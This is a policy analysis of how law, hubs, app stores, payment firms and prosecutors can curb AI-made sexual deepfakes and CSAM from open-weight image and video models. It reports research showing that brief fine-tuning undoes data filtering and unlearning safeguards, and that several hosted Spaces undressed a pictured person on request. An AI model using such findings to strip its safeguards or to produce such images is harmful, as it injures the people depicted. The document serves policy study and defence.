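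US product law usually excuses a maker when someone else substantially alters the product, unless the maker could have foreseen the alteration. Developers publish weights largely so that others can adapt them, so Stability AI would struggle to argue that fine-tuning was unforeseeable. The defence would be much stronger for a developer that had removed sexual content before someone else put it back, so developers already have a legal incentive to filter.

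A developer can also argue that the app's operator would have used another model anyway. That claim was hard to defend in early 2023, when few free models could compete with Stable Diffusion, but it is easier now that dozens can. Sceptics cite the same ease of switching as a reason not to sue.

Section 230 probably protects Stability AI less well than it protects a social network, because the weights are the company's own work. A free speech defence may be more useful to the company. Kamachee and colleagues point out that a model needs much the same abilities to make lawful sexual images of consenting adults as to make NCII, so an order to remove those abilities would also affect the lawful images.

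### Whether a safer model was possible

The plaintiffs' best evidence of a safer design is Stability AI's own second generation of models, which few people used for sexual images. However, a safer model also has to stay safer after other people modify it. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult.

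Filtering the training data is the best-known safeguard. An image model can combine concepts it learned separately, so a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children might be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none. Child safety groups therefore advise developers to keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this advice in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children in a dataset, and the best found 94% of them. In a dataset with 50 million such pictures, it would miss three million.

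They then trained image models from scratch with and without the filter. Testing for CSAM would have been illegal, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the results. If a single request succeeds with probability r, the chance that at least one of n requests succeeds is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

The study measured difficulty as the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. The filtered models needed 9 to 12 requests, so roughly one request in four succeeded. After 16 minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics card, a filtered model needed at most one more request than an unfiltered one. However, the children still looked about three years older because of the filter.

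Better detection would not solve the problem. Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by testing an early Stable Diffusion model on a cartoon character invented after the model was trained. At first, no request could produce the character, but after fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering offers "no protection to open-weight models".

That conclusion covers what a capable offender can do, but not how many people will make the effort. The record of Stable Diffusion's second generation suggests that few do when an older model is at hand, but one skilled person can do the work and share the result with others. The experiment is also limited because it removed pictures of children, whereas most developers who filter remove sexual content, and nobody has run the same test for that.

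Most methods of unlearning, which means removing an ability after training, are brittle because they suppress the ability without destroying the information behind it. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, tried to destroy the information as well. On harmful pictures, their method reverses the usual goal of predicting the noise accurately, and minimizes:

−(prediction error) + β × (distance between the model's inner signals and random noise)

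Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at generating harmful pictures. The other term, weighted by β, scrambles the internal signals the model could use to relearn them. These steps alternate with ordinary training on harmless pictures, which preserves the model's other abilities.

Abdalla and colleagues then tried to fine-tune the harmful content back in. The table sets their results beside those for other safeguards.

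| Safeguard | How it was attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter supplied alongside the model | User switches it off | No resistance |
| Pictures of children removed from training data | 16 minutes of fine-tuning | Almost as easy to misuse as an unfiltered model |
| Earlier unlearning method | Fine-tuning on a removed painting style | Style returned within 100 steps |
| Method of Abdalla and colleagues | Fine-tuning on a removed painting style | Blocked for about 600 steps, then copied its examples without mastering the style |
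| Method of Abdalla and colleagues | Fine-tuning on sexual images | Still resisting at 2,500 steps, where the test ended |

The last result is the best so far, but 2,500 steps is not much computing. Creţu and colleagues ran 5,000 steps in their 16 minutes, so at the same speed 2,500 would take eight minutes. The two experiments differ in other ways, and nobody knows how much longer the method would have kept working. The attack used only about 20 sexual images, far fewer than a determined person could collect. Abdalla and colleagues tested one image model from 2022 and removed one kind of content at a time. They do not claim that the method guarantees immunity.

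Testing a model under fine-tuning would show a developer how well its safeguards hold, but developers have an incentive not to test, because the results become evidence against them if they release a model with weak safeguards anyway. A developer that never tests can plead ignorance. Courts can remove this advantage by asking what a careful developer would have found out.

Developers can also delay publishing a model's weights. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged release, in which a company first offers a model through its own servers, watches how people use it, and fixes problems before publishing the weights. This is a small burden for an established company but may be a heavy one for a university laboratory.

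A committed offender could get past any of these safeguards within an afternoon, but the law does not require them to stop such offenders. Under the P × L > B formula, a developer can be obliged to take a low-cost precaution that prevents some serious harm, even if it often fails. For text models, Casper and colleagues cite a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Filtering images may cost more, since Creţu and colleagues found the best detectors expensive to run, but a company that can afford to train a large image model can probably afford some filtering.

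### What ten developers reported

Kamachee and colleagues searched the technical reports and licences of the ten popular open-weight video model families for any mention of such measures. They also wrote to all ten developers, but only one replied, and only briefly.

| Measure | Developers that mentioned it, out of 10 | Detail given |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | 2 | One sentence from Alibaba; one reply by email |
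| Unlearning or protection against tampering | 0 | None |
| Testing whether the model can make sexual content | 2 | A section on Nvidia's tests; one reply by email |
| Testing under fine-tuning | 0 | None |
| Staged release | 0 | None |
| Ban on NCII in the licence | 5 | From one sentence to two sections |

A ban in the licence is the most common measure and the least effective. Stability AI made two of the ten models, and both licences prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery, but the reports mention none of the other measures.

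The search covered only English documents, and several of the developers are Chinese, so it may have missed some precautions. Still, companies have little reason to hide a precaution that would improve their reputation and help them in court.

Developers could argue that they did no less than their competitors. US courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, although most tug companies did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting new and available devices. That precedent helps the plaintiffs only if the omitted safeguard works, and unlearning for image models is much less reliable than a radio was.

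### Which developers and sellers a court can reach

Stability AI is relatively easy to sue because it has already defended lawsuits in California and its name is on its models. But Alibaba's Wan and Tencent's HunyuanVideo are now more important for video, and both companies are Chinese.

A US court can hear a case against a foreign company if the company directed its business at the place concerned. Alibaba and Tencent both do business in the United States, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York, so a plaintiff who won might be able to collect. It is less clear whether publishing a free file that anyone in the world can download counts as directing business at a particular state, such as Tennessee. MiniMax has a stronger defence because its licence for H3 excludes the United States, so it can argue that it never sought American users, even if Americans use the file.

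Developers of derivative models are even harder to reach, because most people who publish adapters use pseudonyms and many have no assets. They also lack shared standards that a court could apply. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, interviewed 17 people who document generative models on open platforms and found no clear norms about who should describe a model's risks or intended uses. Some interviewees doubted that the norms of responsible AI applied to open-source work. Such doubts might excuse a hobbyist who published a general model with a thin description, but not someone who published an adapter for making sexual images of a named woman.

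Operators of nudify apps are more often judgment-proof than developers are, but public authorities have had some success against them. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most visited nudify websites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator had accepted a $100,000 penalty and a permanent ban on running such sites.

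Closing the sites was a real achievement because it removed them for every customer. Damages only make a site more expensive to run, and someone in Nevada can still use a site that blocks California to alter a picture of a Californian. The city's lawyers also traced anonymous businesses in several countries, which few victims could do. But other sites replaced the ones that closed, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's count of 181 in early 2026 shows.

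Meta took a different approach in June 2025, when it sued a Hong Kong company that had repeatedly advertised a nudify app on Facebook and Instagram despite Meta's attempts to stop it. Meta asked the court to bar the company from advertising on Meta's platforms. A victory would remove one way for the app to find customers but would not shut it down or compensate any victim. Meta could sue in Hong Kong, where the company was based and could not easily ignore a court's orders. A victim in Tennessee would have to hire lawyers there to do the same.

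### Why copyright owners reach further

Copyright owners have had less difficulty getting developers into court. Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025. Three months later, they and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the Chinese company MiniMax there over its video service. *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) still listed the MiniMax case in March 2026, so a Chinese developer can at least face a long lawsuit in the United States. But MiniMax offered American customers a service, unlike someone who only publishes weights.

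Stability AI faces several such cases. Getty Images accuses it of copying more than 12 million photographs for training, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). In October Stability AI and Runway asked another court to dismiss claims over about 104,000 pictures of cars. They argued that the training was fair use, that the claims came too late, and that the output copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). The car-photo suit also names Hugging Face.

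These copyright cases are easier for plaintiffs than a suit over NCII. The developer did the alleged copying itself during training, so the owner need not trace the infringement through fine-tuners, apps and users. Section 230 does not bar intellectual property claims. An owner of registered works can also claim up to $150,000 for each work willfully infringed, without proving a loss. The owners are often large companies that can afford years of litigation.

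One claim in the artists' lawsuit against Stability AI comes closer to the problem of NCII. The artists accuse the company of inducing other people to infringe copyright, as well as infringing directly, according to BakerHostetler's *Andersen v. Stability AI*. The order in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* dismissed some claims and let others continue, including the inducement claim. If the artists win on that claim, victims of NCII could argue that a developer should also be liable for other wrongs that its model encourages. But copyright owners usually want payment for training data, and a developer could pay for every picture it used and still publish a model that makes NCII.

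The studios' suit did not keep MiniMax from publishing weights either. It released H3 about ten months after they sued.

### Rules written for developers

Arkansas's Act 827, from April 2025, lets the state's attorney general sue a developer or provider that "did not have reasonable safeguards in place" (quoted by Kamachee and colleagues) if someone used its image technology to make a deepfake. The state therefore does not have to establish a general duty towards strangers. A court would still have to decide what safeguards are reasonable for an open-weight model, and whether a filter that users can switch off is enough. The attorney general sues on behalf of the state, so a victim may receive nothing. If Congress adopted the White House's proposal to stop states from penalizing developers for users' crimes, Arkansas might lose the power to enforce the Act.

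The European Union's new Product Liability Directive sets a broader rule for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A crime by a user does not reduce the maker's liability if a defect in the product also caused the damage.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. This protects a hobbyist who gives away an adapter, but not a company that charges for a model or demands personal data in return. Alibaba's Wan 2.2 is a more difficult case, because the company gave the model away but sells computing services on which customers can run it. National courts will have to decide whether such releases are commercial. MiniMax requires larger companies to get permission before they use H3, so that model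 may not count as free software.

When a business builds exempt software into its own product, the business is liable for defects, not the volunteer who wrote the software. For a nudify app, the liable business is the operator, who is usually the hardest person to find. When a maker is outside the EU, the injured person can often sue the importer instead, but a file that people download for themselves may have no importer.

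The directive will cover medically recognized psychological injury, such as diagnosed depression, but not an invasion of privacy alone. Models published before December 9, including every version of Stable Diffusion discussed here, remain under the old rules.

### What developers would do under liability

Developers might respond to liability by adding safeguards, keeping their weights private, or avoiding countries where people can sue them. An invented example shows how much their choice depends on the liability rule. A free model brings its developer $3 million worth of publicity and related sales. It causes $10 million in harm, or $5 million if the developer spends $1 million on safeguards, and every victim can sue.

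| Rule | Publish without safeguards | Publish with safeguards | Keep private | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | +$3 million | +$2 million | 0 | Publish without safeguards |
| Negligence, with safeguards counting as reasonable care | −$7 million | +$2 million | 0 | Publish with safeguards |
| Strict liability | −$7 million | −$3 million | 0 | Keep private |

A negligence rule would lead the developer to make the model safer, while strict liability would lead it not to release the model at all, because no safeguard can prevent the remaining harm. Keeping the model private would prevent the most abuse if no substitute existed, but lawful users would lose it too. Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists what those users would lose, including independent research, competition, and the ability to keep sensitive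 data on their own computers.

The result changes if most victims cannot trace their pictures to a model. Suppose only one in twenty can do so and win. The developer then expects to pay $500,000 in damages if it releases a model without safeguards. Because the safeguards cost more than that, it leaves them out under either rule. Reliable ways of identifying the model behind an image might therefore deter developers as much as a stricter law would.

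MiniMax's licence excludes some countries, but the company published the weights anyway. A country can avoid that result only by holding developers liable for foreseeable use of their models there, whatever the licence says. It can enforce such a rule only against companies with business or assets within its reach.

Liability could also push development abroad, but most of the companies behind the best-known open-weight image and video models are already British, German, Israeli or Chinese. A strict rule in the United States alone would mainly discourage American companies, such as Nvidia, from releasing models of this kind.

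Some Chinese developers are considering the risks of open-weight models without being sued. Z.AI, a Beijing company that publishes its own models, wrote a voluntary framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization. The framework recommends stricter testing before release for open-weight models than for closed ones. But its limits concern dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a developer could follow it and still publish a model that makes NCII easily.

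Legal pressure on open-weight developers would matter most for video, because few companies publish strong video models. A negligence rule that reached MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent and Lightricks would cover most of the companies likely to publish the next one, and all four have a business to protect. H3 would remain available, but people who wanted something better would have to wait for a model whose developer had a reason to make it harder to misuse.

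## Measures aimed at model hosts, apps, payments and users

Liability can influence only the models that developers have not yet published. Published models mostly reach abusers through other companies, which host the files, list the apps or process the payments. Since 2025, regulators have pressured some of these companies, prosecutors have seized websites that publish abusive images, and legislatures have started to ban the tools.

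### Model hubs

Hugging Face stores models for download and also runs them. Its "Spaces" are small programs, mostly made by outsiders, that let anyone use a model in a web browser without installing anything. A Space that edits photographs can serve as a free nudify app for someone with little skill.

For *Unmoderated by Design*, an AI Forensics study, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model in June 2026 to read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the finished picture for explicit content, and none checked the request or the uploaded photograph. The researchers then gave the models behind nine of the top-ranked image-editing Spaces a plain six-word prompt to undress the person in an AI-generated picture, and seven produced the undressed image.

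To find out what people want from such tools, they also published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 unique requests, 73% of them sexual. About 655 requests, or three in five, were to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the photograph. About 50 concerned a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognizable person.

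Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a minimum because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. The figure could also be too high, because people refused by other tools are more likely to try an unknown Space, while those who only want to remove a background can use a well-known one. The researchers also could not tell how many of the photographs showed real people. Still, hundreds of people or more seem to have found an unadvertised tool within a week and tried to misuse it.

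Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face for an explanation in a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). According to her letter, the code review covered nearly 500 Spaces, so only about 15 had any check. She also cites press reports that the company acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers but considered it technically impossible to filter requests or scan pictures across the whole platform. Bouchaud told WIRED that the company could do this easily.

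A single filter for all Spaces would probably be hard to build, because each Space is a separate program that handles pictures in its own way. Hugging Face could instead test each image-editing Space before publishing it and ask the author to add a filter if it fails, without monitoring every request. The web page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype from August that automatically found Spaces able to make such images. Hugging Face would have to repeat the test, because authors could change their code after publication.

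No filter can detect whether the woman in a photograph has consented to a nude edit. A hub therefore has to refuse all nude edits of uploaded photographs, including consensual ones, or accept that some will be abusive. Researchers have done little to help. *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 highly cited papers on defences against deepfakes. Thirty-four did not mention NCII, and none designed a defence for it. Most aimed to show that a picture is fake, which does not help a victim when everyone on the forum already knows it is.

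Model files are harder to control than Spaces because they keep working after download. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven words often associated with models for NCII or CSAM and found more than 29,000 models. They caution that a name does not prove a model's purpose, and one of the seven words was "realistic". The count is therefore a poor measure of how many abusive models the hubs host, but moderators could start by checking the models the search found.

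So far Hugging Face has mostly removed files after outsiders reported them. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, in July 2025 the company deleted some of the models the publication had listed but did not ban the people who had uploaded many of them. A year later Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that most of those users still seemed to have accounts. Another user was offering more than a dozen adapters for making sexual images of political figures.

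Uploaders have adapted by being less explicit. Users adopted bland file names after Civitai's ban, and some now choose sample pictures that are suggestive but not nude. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies online deception, told WIRED that these uploaders had probably realized nudity might attract moderators.

After Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, raised concerns in late 2025, Hugging Face changed its rules to require account holders to reduce the risk that their models will produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If the company learns of a breach and does nothing, it risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million, according to SBS News' *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government*. But the new requirement does not specifically cover sexual images of adults, and AI Forensics found almost no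 safeguards in Spaces more than six months later.

In response to the AI Forensics study, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service that receives reports of illegal content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission said it was examining the findings, according to the regulatory news service MLex.

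Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*) could change Hugging Face's incentives. Nvidia has a far larger business to protect from fines and bad publicity. But it also publishes open-weight models and sells the chips people use to run them, so it has reasons to keep the hub as open as it can.

### App stores, search engines and advertising

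People can also find similar tools in phone app stores, without using a hub. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores by hand, and 109 could produce a nude fake of a real person, according to an Indicator report in beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026). The apps are marketed as a way to amuse friends, so a store that only looked for suspicious descriptions would miss them.

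Apple and Google could test the apps in their stores as the researchers did. They could also require face-swapping apps to reject nude pictures, which would have little effect on people who only want to put a friend's face on a film poster. They can enforce such a rule because developers want to stay in their stores, but operators of websites and messaging bots can ignore it.

Most visits to the largest nudify websites do not start with a search, so search engines have less influence than the audit of their results might suggest. If Google ranked these sites lower, most of their visitors would still reach them, though newcomers might not.

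Google has banned advertisements for deepfake pornography services since 2024. Meta's lawsuit against a persistent advertiser suggests that such a ban needs constant enforcement against people who open new accounts under new names.

### Payments and California's AB 621

Cutting off payments should hurt commercial services more than cutting off their advertising, since few operators would run them at a loss. In 2025 Indicator estimated that a group of nudify websites was earning up to $36 million a year. Pressure from payment processors had already led Civitai to ban models of real people. But cutting off payments doesn't affect free services, such as Spaces, and many paid services offer other ways to pay.

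California's AB 621, a law in force since January 2026, lets victims and public prosecutors sue anyone who knowingly helps a deepfake pornography service to operate. If a supplier receives evidence of what the service does and keeps serving it for more than 30 days, the law presumes that the supplier is helping knowingly. A victim can recover up to $250,000 when the defendant acted with malice.

This resembles Shavell's remedy for judgment-proof offenders, and the large companies that host many nudify websites have the assets and control it requires. The notice requirement also spares them from searching for abuse among all their customers. However, a victim has to identify the host before she can send it evidence, and the operator can move to a host with no business in California. Companies may also drop lawful adult websites after a complaint, because checking the complaint costs more than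 losing a small customer.

### Bots on Telegram

Operators who lose a website or an app can still reach customers through Telegram, a messaging service that hosts automated accounts called bots. Some of these bots make sexual images from ordinary photographs. Jarvis's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, a study for the Centre for Information Resilience, cites a 2024 WIRED count of at least 50 such bots with more than four million monthly users combined. The number of people is probably smaller, since one person can use several bots.

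Jarvis spent two weeks in June 2026 examining the bots' public menus, posts and payment pages, without uploading any pictures. Many bots give new users free credits and reward them for bringing in others. Telegram often only provides the menu and delivers the result, while the image-making software, customer balances and a backup website are hosted elsewhere. When Telegram removes a bot, the website can send customers to a replacement.

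Some bots' names ended in numbers in the thirties. Jarvis takes this as a sign that Telegram had removed the earlier ones, though an operator might also run several at once. Many of the backup websites did not open from British connections, but their bots still worked in Britain. Jarvis could open every website he tested through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

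A simple calculation shows why removal by itself achieves little. If a bot stays up for u days before Telegram removes it and its operator takes r days to bring it back, the share of time it is offline is:

r / (r + u)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Telegram takes 29 days to find a bot and the operator replaces it in one day. The bot is then offline about 3% of the time. If Telegram finds each replacement in a day, the bot is offline half the time. If the authorities have also cut off the backup website and the payment account, and rebuilding them takes six days, the share rises to 86%. But if detection still takes 29 days, the six-day rebuild keeps the bot offline only 17% of the time. This example supports Jarvis's advice to treat the bot, its website, its promoters and its payment account as one target.

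When Telegram removes a bot, payment details can help investigators link it to its replacement. An operator can rename a bot in minutes but may keep the same prices, refund wording or cryptocurrency wallet. Several bots share menus and error messages, so they may buy their pictures from one larger service. If they do, closing that service would stop them all. Jarvis calls a shared supplier plausible but does not claim that every bot uses one.

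Telegram could do more than most companies, because it controls both the bots and one way of paying for them. Its rules require bots to sell digital goods in Stars, its own currency. Buyers do not have to enter a name or card details on the invoice, and some bots also take cryptocurrency. Telegram could refuse to process payments for bots whose menus openly offer to undress people.

But Telegram's record is discouraging. In 2024 people used it to share sexual fakes of students and teachers at more than 500 South Korean schools and universities, and the company reportedly cooperated with the authorities only after public pressure. Qiwei and colleagues write that Britain's law against sharing AI-made NCII merely moved the abuse to Telegram and other services that ignore the law, but they give no figures.

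### Seizing websites

Prosecutors have acted against sites that publish finished images. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized two domains that had published sexual fakes of famous women, its first seizure under the Take It Down Act. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that French investigators had counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, and 4 million views a month. Italian police had passed evidence to France, where authorities arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice whom they accuse of helping to run the site.

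Three months later, prosecutors in New York seized 12 domains whose operators had allegedly sold sexual fakes of about 1,200 people, mostly actors, athletes and other public figures. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced no arrests in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026), but said it would continue investigating and watch for the same sites at new addresses.

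In October the FBI and French prosecutors closed a different kind of site. The Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) reports that it offered intimate pictures, including CSAM, stolen from young women's and girls' accounts, and that French police arrested a 25-year-old man as its suspected main administrator. The announcement does not mention AI, so the case is evidence that police in two countries can find an anonymous operator, but not about AI tools.

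Seizing a domain takes away a site's address, but the operator may still have the pictures and can register another name. The arrests in June and October therefore probably matter more than the seizures. When a dominant deepfake site closed in 2025, posting at other sites did not fall. But a site with 4 million monthly views gives each picture a large audience, and its replacement may take months to attract a similar one, so pictures that reappear could each do less harm in the meantime.

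These seizures also did little to help most victims. The first two cases concerned celebrities and other public figures, while almost all the requests that AI Forensics recorded involved private individuals. A teenager who makes a fake of a classmate usually sends it to other pupils and doesn't need a public website.

### Banning the tools

A ban on nudification tools does not require a victim to prove that a particular image harmed her. Minnesota's ban, which allows fines of up to $500,000 per violation, took effect on August 1, 2026. xAI sued three days earlier, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

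On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports that he faulted xAI for waiting three months to ask for emergency relief. He also found that the state's interest in preventing this abuse far outweighed any burden on the company, which could still seek a remedy later if the law proved unconstitutional. He has not ruled on the free speech claims.

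The US Justice Department largely supported xAI's argument, though it had seized deepfake websites three months earlier. Both positions fit the Trump administration's view that the law should punish people who publish such images and leave the makers of AI tools alone.

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, dislikes xAI and nudify apps but thinks the company is right about this law. His Techdirt article *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) compares the ban with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images without consent. The state's supreme court upheld that law in 2020 but refused to treat such images as a new category of unprotected speech. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The law met that test because it covered only a narrow set of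 harmful images and had clear exceptions.

Masnick considers the new ban far too broad to pass the same test. The older law punishes people who have already shared a particular image, but a ban on technology applies before anyone has made one, so it may also prevent an artist or an adult performer from altering a picture of a consenting person. He adds that the ban is not limited to images of children, and that a narrow law on AI-generated CSAM might have survived.

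If xAI wins, Minnesota could pass a narrower law that covers only identifiable people who have not consented. Suppliers would then need some way to check consent, and many would probably refuse to edit photographs of real people into nudes. The narrower law could therefore have much the same effect on Grok as the current one and a better chance of surviving in court.

The European Union's ban covers systems designed to make NCII and systems without reasonable safeguards against it. The European Parliament approved it on June 16, 2026, with a start date of December 2, although member governments still had to adopt it formally. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes the criticism that a ban on apps will miss the tools on Hugging Face. Most of the Spaces that AI Forensics tested were presented as general image editors, so the ban could cover them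 only through its safeguards provision, depending on how regulators interpret it. Regulators would also have to decide whether Hugging Face, the author of the Space or the developer of the model is responsible.

Britain has made it a crime to create or request sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. It has also passed a ban on supplying the tools used to make them, but the ban had not taken effect when Transformer wrote about it in June.

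Australia has shown that regulators can drive some services out of a country without a special ban. eSafety ordered one nudify service, which received 50,000 visits a month from Australians, to start checking users' ages within 14 days. According to eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia*, the service and two associated ones cut off Australian users instead. Unlike the operators in Shavell's theory, this one responded to legal pressure, perhaps because it had little to lose by leaving Australia. Australians with a VPN may still be able to reach the service, but casual users might not bother.

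### Removing images and prosecuting users

The Take It Down Act deals with images after someone has made them. Its criminal offence covers a sexual fake of an identifiable adult only if the image is not a matter of public concern and the publisher either meant to cause harm or did cause it. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule that platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours.

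Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) summarizes a July 2026 report by Court Watch, which follows federal cases. The report covers three successful prosecutions under the Act, all of defendants who had each abused several women. Court Watch doubts that the Act will do much about isolated cases, such as a man who makes images of one former girlfriend. Federal prosecutors have limited time and tend to choose cases with many victims, although isolated cases may account for most of the abuse.

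The removal rule helps a victim only after she finds the picture, and some sites ignore requests. It also puts lawful material at risk, since a platform with two days to decide may delete a picture without checking whether the complaint is genuine.

South Korea has gone further and made it a crime to possess such images, though Qiwei and colleagues point out that the tools remain accessible there. Such a law can apply to someone who uses a model at home, but no company can report what happens on a private computer. The police usually find out only when the offender shares an image or when they search his devices for another reason.

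### How the measures compare

| Measure | What it reaches | Effect on a model already at home | How people get around it | Cost to lawful speech and open research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs delete adapters of real people | New downloads | None | Bland names, other hubs, private sharing | Low, though some subjects may have agreed |
| Hubs test Spaces | Free tools in a browser | None | Changing the code later, moving to another host | Moderate, as some lawful nude images are blocked and authors have extra work |
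| App stores test face-swapping apps | Phone apps | None | Websites and bots | Low |
| Payment firms and hosts cut off services, as under AB 621 | Commercial services | None | Cryptocurrency, foreign hosts | Moderate, as lawful adult sites may lose service |
| Telegram removes bots | Bots and their customers | None | Replacement bots, backup websites | Low |
| Prosecutors seize domains | Sites that publish or sell images | None, but fewer places to publish | New domains | Low, because a court approves each seizure |
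| Legislatures ban tools | Suppliers that a state or country can reach | None | VPNs, foreign suppliers | High if the ban ignores consent |
| Platforms remove images within 48 hours | Public posts | Only once someone posts the image | Private groups, sites that ignore requests | Moderate, because of false complaints |
| The law punishes making or possessing images | Users | Yes, if the police find out | Secrecy | Low if the law is limited to images made without consent |

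Only the offences for users apply directly to someone who already has a model on their own computer. The other measures mainly affect people who need a service, who are also the people most likely to give up when a leading firm refuses their request. A ban on Spaces and bots that undress people would have little effect on an experienced forum member, but a teenager without a good computer might run out of free options.

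The measures also differ in how much they depend on finding the right target. Deleting an adapter named after a particular woman requires little judgment. A hub that deleted all 29,000 models that Kamachee and colleagues found in their search would probably remove many harmless ones, and the makers of abusive models would rename their files.

Open research is harder to separate from the supply of tools. Qiwei and colleagues cite a study of the deepfake site that closed in 2025, where members shared software that drew on 43 academic papers. Hubs could refuse to host research code that someone might adapt for abuse, but the same methods are used in film editing and medical imaging, and anyone who has read the paper can rewrite the code. Testing what finished tools do to a photograph of a person would leave most of that research unaffected.
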